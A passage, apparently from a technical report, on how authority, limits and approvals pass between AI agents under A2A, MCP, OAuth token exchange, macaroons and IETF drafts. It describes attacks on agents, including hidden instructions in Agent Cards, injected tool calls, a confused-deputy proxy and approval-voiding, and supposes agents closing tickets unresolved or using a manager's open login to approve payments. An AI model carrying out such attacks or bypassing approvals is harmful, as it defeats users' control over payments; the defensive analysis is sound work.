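*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers the formula as a model and leaves open how such losses compound along real chains. Benchmarks such as *MasDrift* directly measure what happens at handoffs. The book's account of the causes is more useful than the 3 percent figure. An agent can depart from what a user wants without having interests of its own. It may follow an incomplete instruction too literally, for example by closing support tickets unresolved when told to resolve them quickly. It may also act on information the user never saw, and the user may see the outcome but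 not the steps that led to it. Narrowing an agent's authority limits the damage from such mistakes but does not make them less frequent.

### Responsibility, accountability and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* defines delegation to include, besides a transfer of authority, responsibility for the task, accountability for the outcome, clear roles and intent, and a basis for trust between the parties. Some of these elements can be specified precisely enough for a program to check.

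*DelegateGuard* (2026) partly formalizes purpose by attaching a purpose label to each grant and letting an agent pass on only the same purpose or a narrower one. For example, an agent that may summarize contracts can delegate the formatting of a summary but cannot add an outside web address as a destination. The check covers the label and the permitted operations, not the quality of the summary.

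Muruaga tested a similar idea by having the user declare in advance which actions and resources belong to the task. To simulate an agent under an attacker's control, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool calls directly into AgentDojo tasks. Checking actions against the declared task reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 percent, and of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task. These checks can thus block actions that don't belong to the task, but often can't distinguish a good action from a bad one of the same type.

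*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "contract-first decomposition" to make results checkable as well. An agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, it splits the task into smaller parts until each outcome can be verified that way. For example, checking 40 payments could become 40 comparisons of invoice and order amounts, plus 40 comparisons of account numbers with the supplier register. Someone would still have to judge whether a well-made invoice is fraudulent.

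The framework relies on signed reports for accountability. Vendor B's agent would monitor the bank's agent, sign a report on its performance and send it to vendor A's assistant. The assistant would judge how well vendor B monitors others, perhaps relying on an outside certifier, instead of monitoring the bank's agent directly. The signature proves that vendor B made the report but doesn't prove that the report is true, and each further delegation adds another party the user must trust. A signature can also show who accepted a task, though contract and law determine who must pay if it goes wrong.

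Trust is the hardest to verify. *Intelligent AI Delegation* defines it as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent will do the task within the explicit constraints and in line with the user's implicit intent. Reputation is the public record that informs this belief. Software can enforce a minimum reputation score, but an agent can earn a high score by accepting only easy jobs. Even a good history does not prove that the next job will go well.

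Under the framework, agents should also question instructions that are permitted but unclear. It uses the term "zone of indifference", from research on organizations, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If that range is wide, "get them ready to go" can pass through all three agents without any asking whether the manager has approved the batch. A developer can test how often an agent asks about such requests, but cannot prove that it will notice the next one.

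The manager can ask for evidence that is easier to check than good judgment. For every invoice, Vendor B could return the order number and the two amounts it compared. The assistant could easily look up the orders itself and recheck all 40. That would expose a skipped invoice or a wrong comparison, but not a fraudulent order already entered in the company's records.

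## What the MCP and A2A specifications carry and leave out

Vendor A's assistant could copy the manager's approval condition into its message to vendor B. Whether the assistant has to do so depends partly on the protocol that carries the message. A2A connects one agent to another, and MCP connects an agent to tools and data. In both specifications, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, and MAY marks an option. The specifications show what a conforming system may omit, but not what real systems do, since many send more than the minimum and some may not conform at all.

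Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, that June. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a similar protocol from IBM merged into A2A in August 2025. A2A version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and a minor update followed in May. In August 2026, A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

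### An invoice check as an A2A task

The assistant first reads vendor B's Agent Card, a file that describes an agent and usually sits at a standard address on its operator's website. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to give the agent's name, description, version, network addresses, optional features, accepted formats and skills. The operator's name and the ways a caller can authenticate are optional. The card has no field for other companies that the agent relies on, so vendor B's card need not mention the bank.

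Attackers can fake or tamper with cards. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) recounts two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where callers send work. In "context poisoning", the attacker hides instructions in a card's descriptions, which the calling agent's model reads.

Version 1.0 sets out how to sign a card. Vendor B leaves out the signature field, arranges the rest in a standard form so that every computer produces the same bytes, and signs the result with a private key. The assistant puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the address since vendor B signed the card, the check fails. But the specification does not require vendor B to sign, and it only recommends that the assistant check.

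A valid signature also doesn't show who holds the key. The signature can include a web address for fetching the public key, so an impostor could sign a fake card and link to its own key. The assistant needs a list of trusted keys, or some other evidence that the key belongs to vendor B. Ghumare treats whether to delegate work to the company behind the key as a separate decision. Signing also doesn't protect the assistant if the signer wrote the hidden instructions.

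The assistant next obtains a credential outside A2A and sends it in the header of each web request, separately from the message. Vendor B must authenticate each request, but it sets its own rules for what the caller may do. Those rules may depend on the skill requested, the action attempted, the data involved and the token's scopes, or permissions. A card need not list any authentication method, and it is unclear what an agent that lists none must do to meet the authentication requirement.

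The assistant then sends its message, which must have an identifier, a role and some content. The content can be text, files, links or structured data, so the assistant might attach the 40 invoices and write "validate these and get them ready to go". The role shows only which side sent the message, with "user" for the calling side and "agent" for the called side. When vendor B's agent calls the bank, its messages carry the role "user" even though the finance manager never saw them.

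Vendor B can answer a simple request with a plain message. For longer work, it creates a task with its own identifier and a status, such as submitted or working. The task can pause for more information or for authorization, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The assistant can check the status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give vendor B an address for notifications.

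Results should come back as artifacts, which are outputs such as documents or tables. Here the artifact might be a table with a verdict on each invoice, but A2A requires only an identifier and some content. Vendor B itself reports the task as "completed", and an agent that skipped half the invoices could report the same state.

A task is hard to change once work has begun. A task that has ended accepts no further messages, so if the manager adds a condition after that, the assistant has to open a new task. The assistant can ask vendor B to cancel a running task, but the specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. Nor does it require vendor B's agent to pass the cancellation on to the bank, where a separate task may still be running.

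### Hidden workings and separate conversations

A guiding principle of the A2A Protocol specification is that each agent's inner workings stay hidden from the others. Vendor B can therefore change its model or rewrite its software without breaking the connection. But the assistant receives the same "working" status whether vendor B's agent is comparing amounts or has already asked the bank to pay.

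Messages and tasks can also carry a context identifier, which groups them into one conversation. The identifier covers only the exchange between a caller and the agent it called, so it doesn't track a job through every company involved. Vendor B's agent might reuse the assistant's identifier when it calls the bank. The bank's agent may accept the identifier, but if it can't, it must reject the request with an error. The specification discourages callers from supplying their own identifiers unless they know how the other agent will handle them.

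The payment example would therefore normally produce at least two conversations with unrelated identifiers, and only vendor B would know that they belong to the same job. Ghumare reports that developers complain about this lack of visibility and advises them to record task and context identifiers from the start. These records help each company follow its own part of the work, but someone still has to match them across companies.

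Vendor B also decides which messages to keep in a task's history. According to the specification, messages exchanged before the task existed may be missing. These could include the assistant's opening instruction, so the task record that vendor B later returns may omit "pay nothing before approval" even if the assistant wrote it.

### Asking for approval during a task

An agent that lacks permission for a step can pause and ask. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Protocol specification already covered an agent that needed extra credentials partway through a task, and version 1.0 describes how the request can travel back up a chain. Suppose the bank refuses to release the batch without the finance manager's approval:

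1. The bank's agent moves its task to the state "authorization required" and explains what it needs.
2. Vendor B's agent, which cannot approve the payment, moves its own task to the same state.
3. Vendor A's assistant sees the request and asks the manager.
4. The manager approves, and the credential goes directly to the bank's agent over a secure channel outside A2A.

The last step avoids sending the credential back through the chain, where every agent could read it. If companies send it that way anyway, the specification recommends tying it to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting any sensitive content.

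This procedure protects the manager only if the bank's agent asks. If the bank's rules let vendor B release payments, the manager's condition does not trigger a pause. The request can also lose detail on its way to the manager. Each agent writes its own explanation for pausing, and the specification does not require it to repeat the previous agent's words. A request to release 40 payments could reach the manager as "Please confirm the batch".

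The approval itself has no standard meaning either. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity software for agents, quotes a working draft of a further clause, §7.6.4. Under this draft, A2A does not define what an authorization covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, so the agent's developer, the credential issuer or an A2A extension must do so. Pausing a task does not authorize anything, and an agent may not assume that a credential obtained during a pause covers later messages on the same task.

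An Agent Card can list the permissions each skill requires, but an A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants to use, so Vendor B's agent infers it from the text. AGNTCY points out that ordinary access-control software therefore has no named operation to check when the message arrives. The software can intervene later, when the agent calls a particular tool, but by then the agent may already have done several steps of unwanted work.

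AGNTCY proposes that callers declare the intended skill, actions and resources with each message. A declaration could narrow the caller's permissions but not widen them. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an orchestrator why an online checkout is slow. A specialist agent concludes that it should restart the payment service, which requires the engineer's approval. AGNTCY says existing technology can handle five of the nine steps from request to completion. The other four need the declaration, a connection between approval software and A2A's paused state, and a standard format for the resulting authorization.

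### Extensions that an agent may ignore

Anyone can add fields to A2A by defining an extension and naming it with a web address. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card, and a caller lists the ones it wants to use when it sends a request. The finance manager's company could define an extension with a field for "release nothing without the manager's approval", so ordinary software could read the condition.

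Under the A2A Protocol specification, an agent that doesn't support a requested extension should ignore it and carry on, unless its own card marks the extension as required. The called agent can therefore require an extension, but the caller has no equivalent setting. This rule is sensible for an extension that formats citations, but if the extension sets a payment limit, the called agent can ignore the limit without returning an error.

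The assistant can read vendor B's card and refuse to delegate if the extension is missing, but this protects only the hop to vendor B. Vendor B's agent would have to make the same check before calling the bank, and the assistant cannot see whether it did.

### One token for one recipient

In the payment example, the assistant uses MCP to fetch invoices from the company's accounting system. The system's MCP server offers tools such as "list invoices", and each request names the tool. An access rule can therefore let the assistant list invoices but not delete them, without interpreting any text.

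Authorization is optional in MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), servers reached over the web that support it should follow the specification's rules. Tools that run on the user's own machine should instead take credentials from their environment, which is a form of ambient authority. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that authorization is still optional in the July 2026 revision.

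The web rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The assistant asks an authorization server for access and names the accounting server in a field called "resource". The manager signs in and consents, and the authorization server issues a short-lived token for that one recipient. The assistant sends the token with each request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires callers to name the recipient and servers to check that each token is meant for them. If the accounting server leaks a token, other servers that follow the rule will refuse it. Naming the recipient limits the token in this way only if the authorization server supports the "resource" field.

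Suppose the accounting server needs data from the bank on which invoices the company has already paid. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, it must obtain a separate token for the bank and must not forward the assistant's token. If it forwarded the assistant's token, the bank might assume that the accounting server had already checked it, or might record the request under the wrong name.

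The ban can cause a problem in a chain, because the new token may identify only the accounting server and not the finance manager. If so, the bank cannot tell whom the server is acting for. Preserving the manager's identity requires another mechanism, such as token exchange, in which an authorization server swaps one token for another that can still identify the user.

### A proxy as confused deputy

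MCP's own Model Context Protocol security guidance warns of a confused deputy at proxy servers. Suppose a software company runs an MCP proxy that connects many AI applications to an accounting provider. The provider knows all of them by one fixed identifier, the proxy's. New applications can register with the proxy automatically. An attack could then run as follows:

1. The manager connects a legitimate application through the proxy and consents on the provider's page. The provider leaves a cookie in the manager's browser to remember the consent.
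2. An attacker registers another application with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker gets the manager to click a link that starts an access request for this application.
4. The provider sees the cookie and the familiar identifier, so it skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and gains access to the manager's accounting data.

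The manager consented to the proxy's identifier while using one application, and the attacker exploited that consent through another. Like Tymshare's operating system, the provider correctly identified the deputy but could not tell whose request it was carrying out. The specification therefore requires such a proxy to get the user's consent for each newly registered application before contacting the provider.

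The July 2026 revision also discourages automatic registration. It recommends that an application identify itself with a web address where the authorization server can fetch the application's details. This ties the application to a domain that someone controls but does not establish that the owner is honest, so the user's consent still matters.

### What a minimal message omits

The table compares what should reach the last agent with what the specifications provide. The numbers refer to clauses of the A2A specification, and the names in the last column refer to parts of the MCP specification.

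| What ought to travel | A2A version 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Optional, as free text (§4.1.4, §4.1.6) | Possible by extension; a core request names a tool and gives its inputs (Tools) |
| Constraints | Optional, as free text (§4.1.6); machine-readable form possible by extension (§4.6) | Possible by extension (Extensions) |
| Identity of the originating user | Absent from the message (§4.1.4); optional in the caller's credential (§7.5, §13.1) | Optional, through the access token (Authorization: Protocol Requirements) |
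| Delegated limits | Optional, as token scopes (§7.5); narrowing at each hop possible by extension (§4.6) | Limit to one recipient required if the server uses MCP's authorization (Token Audience Binding and Validation) |
| Approval requirements | Optional pause (§7.6); standard meaning of the approval absent (§7.6.4, working draft) | Possible by extension (Tasks) |
| Data provenance | Possible by extension (§4.6.2) | Possible by extension (Extensions) |

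No entry in the A2A column is a requirement. The assistant can omit the approval condition, and vendor B's agent can authenticate the assistant without receiving the manager's name, then call the bank with its own credential. The bank checks that credential, pays the batch and marks its task as completed. All three agents have followed the A2A specification, even though the bank paid before the manager approved.

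The A2A specification includes an example extension that shows provenance by attaching sources to a climate report. Vendor B could similarly attach order numbers to its verdicts if both companies supported a suitable extension.

Handling approvals through MCP also requires agreement between the companies. AGNTCY describes an extension called Tasks that lets a tool report that it needs input before it continues, but both sides have to opt in. An approval could thus pass through one state in MCP and another in A2A, and the companies would have to make sure that both states referred to the same decision.

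### The dispute over authorization

Critics regard A2A's lack of permission rules as a serious gap. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, objects that A2A deliberately leaves authorization out of the protocol. It argues that broad OAuth tokens cannot constrain agents that keep routing data through further services, and that companies need to check permissions for individual tasks and documents. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) says that agents have no standard way to prove who they are, what qualifies them or on whose authority they act.

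Auth0, an identity company that has worked with Google Cloud on A2A's authentication, raised similar questions. It asked how a user consents when an agent acts for them, and how the receiving agent can verify that the user is allowed to perform the action. In the payment example, the bank has to answer both questions about a manager whose name it may never have received.

Defenders reply that a communication protocol should reuse identity standards that companies already trust. Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A treats agents as standard enterprise applications that use ordinary web credentials. An IETF draft (July 2026) also applies existing standards to agents generally instead of inventing a new identity system. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a paper that Google staff helped coordinate, likewise attributes the critical risks to how companies implement and use A2A.

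Those who defend leaving permissions out of the protocol have a good case. A bank would be unlikely to let a messaging standard determine who may release payments. Developers have also spent years finding the weaknesses in OAuth, and a new system would have to repeat much of that work.

But Reece found that existing mechanisms cannot settle every question of delegation between organizations. Even if vendor B and the bank used OAuth correctly, they could still disagree about what permission to "process" a batch allows. The critics' better point is that companies need to agree on that meaning, whether or not A2A defines it.

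The A2A project has an experimental extension that could supply part of this. It lets an agent request signed credentials from its caller during a task. The bank's agent could use it to ask for proof of the manager's approval before releasing the batch. Vendor B would also need to support the extension, and the companies would still have to agree on which proof counts as approval.

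## Credentials that carry identity and limits between organizations

A2A and MCP leave it to a credential to show whom vendor B's agent acts for and what it may do. Reece's August 2026 draft does not design such a credential, but it lists ten requirements that one should meet between organizations. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Subject | Requirement | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | No hop passes on more than it received, and the recipient can check this from the credential alone (R1) | The bank can see that vendor B got no extra rights |
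| Authority | The presenter proves that it holds the right cryptographic key (R4) | A thief who copies vendor B's token cannot use it |
| Authority | Intermediaries cannot change whom the chain acts for (R5) | Vendor B cannot substitute another customer for the manager |
| Authority | The agent's authority and the user's own rights must both allow the action (R6) | The bank checks vendor B and the manager |
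| Organizations | The recipient needs no prior agreement for this particular interaction (R2) | The bank can deal with a vendor that the assistant has just found |
| Organizations | The recipient can decide without calling the originating organization (R3) | A payment does not wait for the company's server |
| Organizations | The recipient can check revocations offline and limit the age of its information (R7) | The bank refuses if its list of withdrawn permissions is too old |
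| Organizations | The scheme works with systems already in use (R9) | Nobody has to replace A2A or OAuth |
| People and records | Each party's records reveal tampering and fit together (R8) | An investigator can combine the three companies' logs |
| People and records | Designated actions need a person's approval at the moment of execution (R10) | The bank releases the batch only after the manager approves it |

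### Exchanging one token for another

The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which appeared in 2020 as RFC 8693, defines the token swap that can preserve the user's identity from one call to the next. Suppose vendor A's assistant calls vendor B with a token that represents the finance manager, and vendor B exchanges it for a token that the bank accepts. The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "authorization-server",
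  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "scope": "load-drafts",
  "exp": 1796500000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "vendor-b-invoice-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "vendor-a-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" is the user, and "exp" is the expiry time. The outer "act" identifies the agent acting now, and the inner "act" identifies the agent before it in the chain. A longer chain would have more nested "act" layers.

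RFC 8693, however, requires the bank to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The bank can log vendor A's involvement, but if it learns that an attacker has taken over vendor A's assistant, the standard gives it no way to refuse requests for that reason. In the 1993 calculus of Abadi and colleagues, by contrast, the entire chain is part of the name that the bank would look up.

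The "act" entries also contain only identities, not a scope or an expiry date for each hop, so the bank cannot tell whether vendor B received less authority than the assistant had. The authorization server writes the chain on its own, as *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so an entry does not prove that the assistant agreed to delegate. In March 2026, members of the OAuth mailing list discussed "delegation chain splicing", in which an attacker gets into the chain between two legitimate hops, according to WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem*.

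The token can even omit the agents. If vendor B presents only the manager's token and none of its own, the new token has no actor entry, and the request appears to the bank to come from the manager. A "may_act" field can name a party that may act for the user, which helps the authorization server refuse others. But the manager could hardly have listed vendor B in advance if the assistant chose it a minute ago.

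Many OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens, which Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares to cash because anyone who holds one can use it. An optional OAuth extension ties a token to a key, so a thief needs the key as well. Token exchange can meet R4 with this extension, and it suits R6 well because the bank sees both the manager and vendor B, but it does not meet R1.

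### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server at every hop, so an outage there stops the whole chain. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. The token relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can derive the key from the code.

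For the 40 payments, a macaroon could work as follows:

1. The bank chooses a secret root key K and a random identifier n. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n).
2. The bank adds the restriction "account = 5521" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "account = 5521"). It gives the company n, the restriction and s₁, and the company passes them to the assistant.
3. The assistant adds "operation = load draft" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = load draft"). It gives vendor B n, both restrictions and s₂.
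4. Vendor B sends all of this to the bank with its request. Starting from K, the bank recomputes the codes and compares the last one with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

Vendor B can add a third restriction because s₂ serves as the key for the next code. To remove "operation = load draft", it would have to present s₁, which it never received and cannot derive from s₂. If it edits the restriction, the codes no longer match. Adding a looser restriction doesn't widen its authority, because the bank enforces all of them. All this assumes the assistant hands over only the narrowed macaroon. If it forwards its own by mistake, vendor B gets the wider authority.

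The bank approves a request only if it can confirm that every restriction is met, so a restriction it doesn't understand blocks the request. But an A2A agent may ignore an extension it doesn't support and proceed. Blocking is the safer default for a payment limit, though the companies must agree on terms in advance or legitimate requests will be blocked too.

A macaroon can also require proof from another party, a condition that Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat. Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for releasing payments, and the manager's company adds the condition that its approval service must confirm the manager's consent. The condition contains a new secret key in two encrypted copies, one for the approval service and one for the bank. Once the manager approves, the service uses this key to sign a second macaroon, which might be valid for five minutes and only for this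 exact batch. Vendor B attaches it to the request. The bank decrypts its copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon, even if it has never dealt with the approval service.

The company should add this condition before the assistant receives the macaroon. If the assistant added it, the assistant would still have the earlier version without the condition.

That comes close to the approval guarantee the manager wants, but only the bank can verify the macaroon. Checking it requires the root key, and anyone with that key could rewrite the restrictions. Vendor B therefore can't tell whether the macaroon is genuine until it tries to use it. The bank also has to issue the macaroon, and the accounting system would need to issue another for its invoices. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons' only advantages over older schemes based on public-key certificates are efficiency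 and easier adoption. They outline a public-key version that other parties could verify.

Madden (2024) notes that macaroons can hold OAuth limits such as scope and expiry but have no formal standard. Zhou and Zhang apply them to agents in CAPMAS, a system that selects an agent's permissions by their meaning and then issues macaroons that later agents can only narrow. The cryptography stops the permissions from growing but cannot correct a poor initial choice. WorkOS reports that an IETF draft on "attenuating authorization tokens" would similarly let a recipient check the narrowing without contacting the original authorization server.

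### Signed records for every hop

Liu and colleagues keep the authorization server but have it sign a record of each delegation. Their draft builds on identity chaining, an OAuth design for carrying a user's identity from one organization's authorization server to another's. For the payment batch, the sequence would be:

1. The manager authorizes the assistant.
2. The assistant asks the company's authorization server for a grant that lets vendor B load drafts at the bank.
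3. The server may ask the manager to approve vendor B. The draft recommends this for new agents, risky operations and most delegations to another organization.
4. The server signs a record of the delegation and returns the grant, which the assistant passes to vendor B.
5. Vendor B presents the grant to the bank's authorization server. That server checks the signatures and limits, then issues a local token that includes the record.

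Each record identifies the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time. It can also include the scope, a detailed policy and a short description of the job. The receiving agent in one record must be the delegating agent in the next, which makes it harder to insert an outsider into the chain.

The draft also recommends that the delegating agent sign the record. Otherwise, everyone has to trust the authorization server, and an attacker who controls it could invent a delegation. With the second signature, the attacker would also need the agent's key.

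Checking that authority has narrowed is harder than checking signatures. The scope and policy fields are optional, so a minimal record shows the bank who delegated to whom but not what each of them could do. Even when a record includes a policy, comparing it with the previous one can be difficult. In one of the draft's examples, agent A gives agent B a policy that allows only "cart_op", and agent B gives agent C a policy that allows only "inventory_check" for item 123. Taken literally, agent C's policy permits an action that agent B's did not, even though agent C's job looks smaller. The policies are consistent only if everyone agrees that checking stock is part of managing a cart.

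Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no practical test for narrowing in complex policy languages, and they let the recipient rely on the authorization server's signature instead. This falls short of R1, which requires the recipient to verify the narrowing from the credential alone.

Authority can also widen before any of these checks begin. In another of the draft's examples, the user confirms "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The resulting token records that the system interpreted this to cover inventory operations, with the expansion rated "medium". An auditor can see that interpretation, but even if every later hop narrows the authority correctly, the agents can still exceed what the user had in mind.

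Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to a token, so a chain of five hops, the recommended maximum, can add up to 5 kilobytes. Common web proxies limit a request's headers to about 8 kilobytes. The current version covers only chains in a single line, not an orchestrator that sends work down two paths that later meet at the same agent.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who took part. In its "declared" profiles, the recipient trusts the authorization server's account of the chain. In its "verified" profiles, each agent also signs its own step, and a running cryptographic commitment links the steps. All tokens in a workflow share one identifier, which A2A does not guarantee across separate conversations.

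Companies can also let a recipient see the whole chain, selected parts of it, or only the current agent. Vendor B may not want the bank to know which other firms it works with. But a bank that sees only vendor B cannot refuse a request because of an earlier agent in the chain. Showing the bank the full chain lets it do so, which fills the gap that RFC 8693 leaves.

A chain with hidden parts can still be verified later, as long as the participants have kept their signed proofs. A signed step proves that an agent took part, but it does not prove that what the agent passed on was harmless. Prasad and colleagues leave content safety and the business rules for granting access outside their design.

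### Purchase mandates

Payment companies have tried to put more of the user's intent into the credential. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a mandate, a statement of what an agent may buy. A user who is present can sign for a particular cart and price, while one who will be away can sign an intent mandate with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date.

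For the 40 invoices, the manager could sign a list of payees, accounts and amounts. The bank could then check each payment against the list, however many agents had handled the request. Signing a general instruction in advance is more convenient but leaves more to interpretation. If the manager signs "pay these suppliers once someone has properly checked their invoices, up to $200,000 in total", the bank can enforce the names and the total, but someone still has to judge whether the check was proper. The signature shows that the manager agreed to the wording, but the agent may have understood it differently.

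### Withdrawing permission without a call home

Suppose the manager loses confidence in vendor B at 10:01 and withdraws its permission. The surest way for the bank to find out is to ask the manager's company before each action. Reece wants the bank to be able to decide without such a call, because the call adds delay and makes the payment depend on the company's server. The call also lets the company track when and where its agents use their authority.

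The bank can instead keep a signed list of withdrawn permissions and refuse requests when the list is too old. If the bank updates its list every ten minutes, vendor B might keep its access until 10:10. Updating every few seconds would nearly eliminate that delay, but then a short outage at the company would block legitimate payments. Reece suggests setting the age limit according to the consequences of the action. The bank might accept an hour-old list for loading a draft but require a very recent one for releasing money.

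Liu and colleagues offer three ways to detect a withdrawal: tokens that last only 5 to 15 minutes, notices between authorization servers, or a direct query about each token. The direct query is the call home that R3 is meant to avoid. With macaroons, the bank can instead require a recent statement from a revocation service, which vendor B has to fetch before making the request. The bank then makes no call, but vendor B still depends on the revocation service being available.

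Withdrawing one permission should also end everything that depends on it. Under the Liu draft, if the assistant's delegation to vendor B ends, any authority that vendor B passed on ends too. But more than one person may have authorized the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a design, VERA, that lets an agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains. If a purchasing director had also authorized vendor B, it would keep its access after the finance manager withdrew permission, and the manager might not know why.

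### First contact with an unknown company

Before the bank can check vendor B's signature, it needs vendor B's public key and, as with signed Agent Cards, evidence that the key belongs to the real vendor B. Reece separates these tasks. Public infrastructure can supply the key, but under any protocol somebody has to link it to the real company at least once.

Once the bank has made the connection, vendor B can sign each new key with its old one, so the bank can follow the changes without repeating the check. The bank can also limit what it accepts from a newcomer to actions such as loading a draft batch, where a mistake about who acted is much easier to correct than a $200,000 payment to the wrong recipient.

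The current drafts mostly assume that this trust already exists. Liu and colleagues require the bank's authorization server to trust the signing key of the company's server. Another individual draft at the IETF, in which each agent signs its part in the chain, also relies on existing trust for the agents' keys. That assumption is reasonable for a bank and its business customer, which have a contract, but less so for the vendor that the assistant found a minute ago.

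### One approval for one exact action

The manager's most important instruction was to pay nothing before approval. R10 tightens the conditions for such approvals. The delegated authority itself must include the approval requirement, and a recipient that doesn't recognize that requirement must refuse the action. The approval must match the action's details and the person it is for, and it can permit that action only once.

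The approval service could compute a digest of the batch, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the list of payees, accounts and amounts. The manager approves that digest, and the bank computes its own from the batch it receives. If vendor B has changed one account number, the digests differ and the bank refuses the batch. The two systems first need a shared format, because "$1,000" and "1000.00 USD" would otherwise produce different digests. R10 requires refusal whenever the conversion between formats is missing or ambiguous.

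To enforce "only once," the bank has to record which approvals it has already used, because if vendor B sends the approved request twice, the second copy also carries a valid approval. If the bank runs several servers, they have to coordinate, and when they can't, they should refuse the request rather than risk a second payment. If the connection drops after the bank has started a payment, the parties have to find out whether the payment went through before vendor B tries again with the same approval.

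A refused request must leave the approval intact. Otherwise, an attacker could void the manager's approval of the correct batch by submitting one that differs by a cent, which the bank would reject. By repeating this, the attacker could keep the manager approving the same payments all day. Reece notes that in the logs, such an attack would look like a security check working correctly.

A digest can prove which text the manager's approval covers, and software may be able to prove that the text appeared on a screen. But no software can prove that the manager read it, let alone understood the batch. If the screen showed only "Please confirm the batch", the bank would learn little about what the manager wanted, even from a technically perfect approval.

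Reece includes reports from two implementers, and both stopped at the same point: carrying the approval requirement inside the delegated authority.

- Iman Schrock reported in July 2026 that EMILIA handles exact actions, offline checks and single use. The OAuth-based format it relies on does not yet carry the approval requirement from hop to hop.
- Arun Thallapelly reported in August that OASNT compares digests of the action, the text on the approver's screen and the specific request. It keeps the approval requirement in the recipient's own rules and does not currently try to put it in the delegated authority.

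Reece takes this as a sign that current formats are the obstacle. The evidence is fairly thin, because Schrock ran into a limitation of the format but Thallapelly had not attempted this part. Both also contributed to the draft, and Schrock's suggestions shaped R10. Reece has a third implementation that reportedly exercises all ten requirements, but has not yet published the details.

Keeping the rule at the recipient, as OASNT does, can work well for the bank's own policies. If the bank requires approval for every payment above $10,000, no intermediary can remove that rule. But the bank would not know that this manager also wants to approve smaller payments unless the company had arranged this with the bank beforehand. A macaroon could carry the manager's condition if the bank had issued the macaroon and understood the condition.

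### Another way into the account

All ten requirements work only if the agent has no other way to reach the same resource, such as the manager's stored password or a browser where the manager is logged in to the bank. If the agent uses that open session, the bank sees an ordinary request from the manager, and none of the checks on the token apply.

The problem is especially serious for approvals. An agent that can use the manager's login can also click "approve", and no record at the bank can show that the manager, rather than the agent, did so. Reece therefore recommends that the bank conclude from a successful check only that the token it received was valid. If the bank cannot rule out other ways the action could have been taken, it should report "indeterminate" on whether the manager's delegation governed the action.

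To close the gap, companies can run agents in an environment with no stored passwords or open sessions, or the bank can reject ordinary logins for requests that come from agents. The second option works only if the bank can tell an agent using a browser from a person using one. Keeping credentials away from agents looks more practical. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP in which a separate custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a standardized description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches. The agent never gets a password it could misuse, but the company must trust and protect the custodian.

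### How settled the designs are

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. A working group may later adopt it, and only some adopted drafts become standards. Flanagan stresses that discussion in the OAuth working group does not mean the group has accepted a proposal.

| Design | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | Published standard since 2020 |
| Identity chaining between organizations | Adopted by the OAuth working group, which was conducting its final review in November 2025 |
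| Reece's ten requirements | Still an individual draft on December 1, 2026, after the IETF's November meeting |
| Delegation records of Liu and colleagues | Individual draft from June 2026; this version expires on December 8 |
| Actor chains of Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft from June 2026; this version expires on December 17 |
| Macaroons | Research design from 2014 with no formal standard |

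The date for identity chaining comes from the IETF's minutes (2025). The individual drafts are only a few of the many that members have to read. In June 2026, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one member of the OAuth group was tracking more than 70 links on agents and delegation, and complained that there was too much for one person to read.

Like A2A's defenders, other participants would rather extend existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It would help with R9, but Schrock's implementation got stuck on existing formats.

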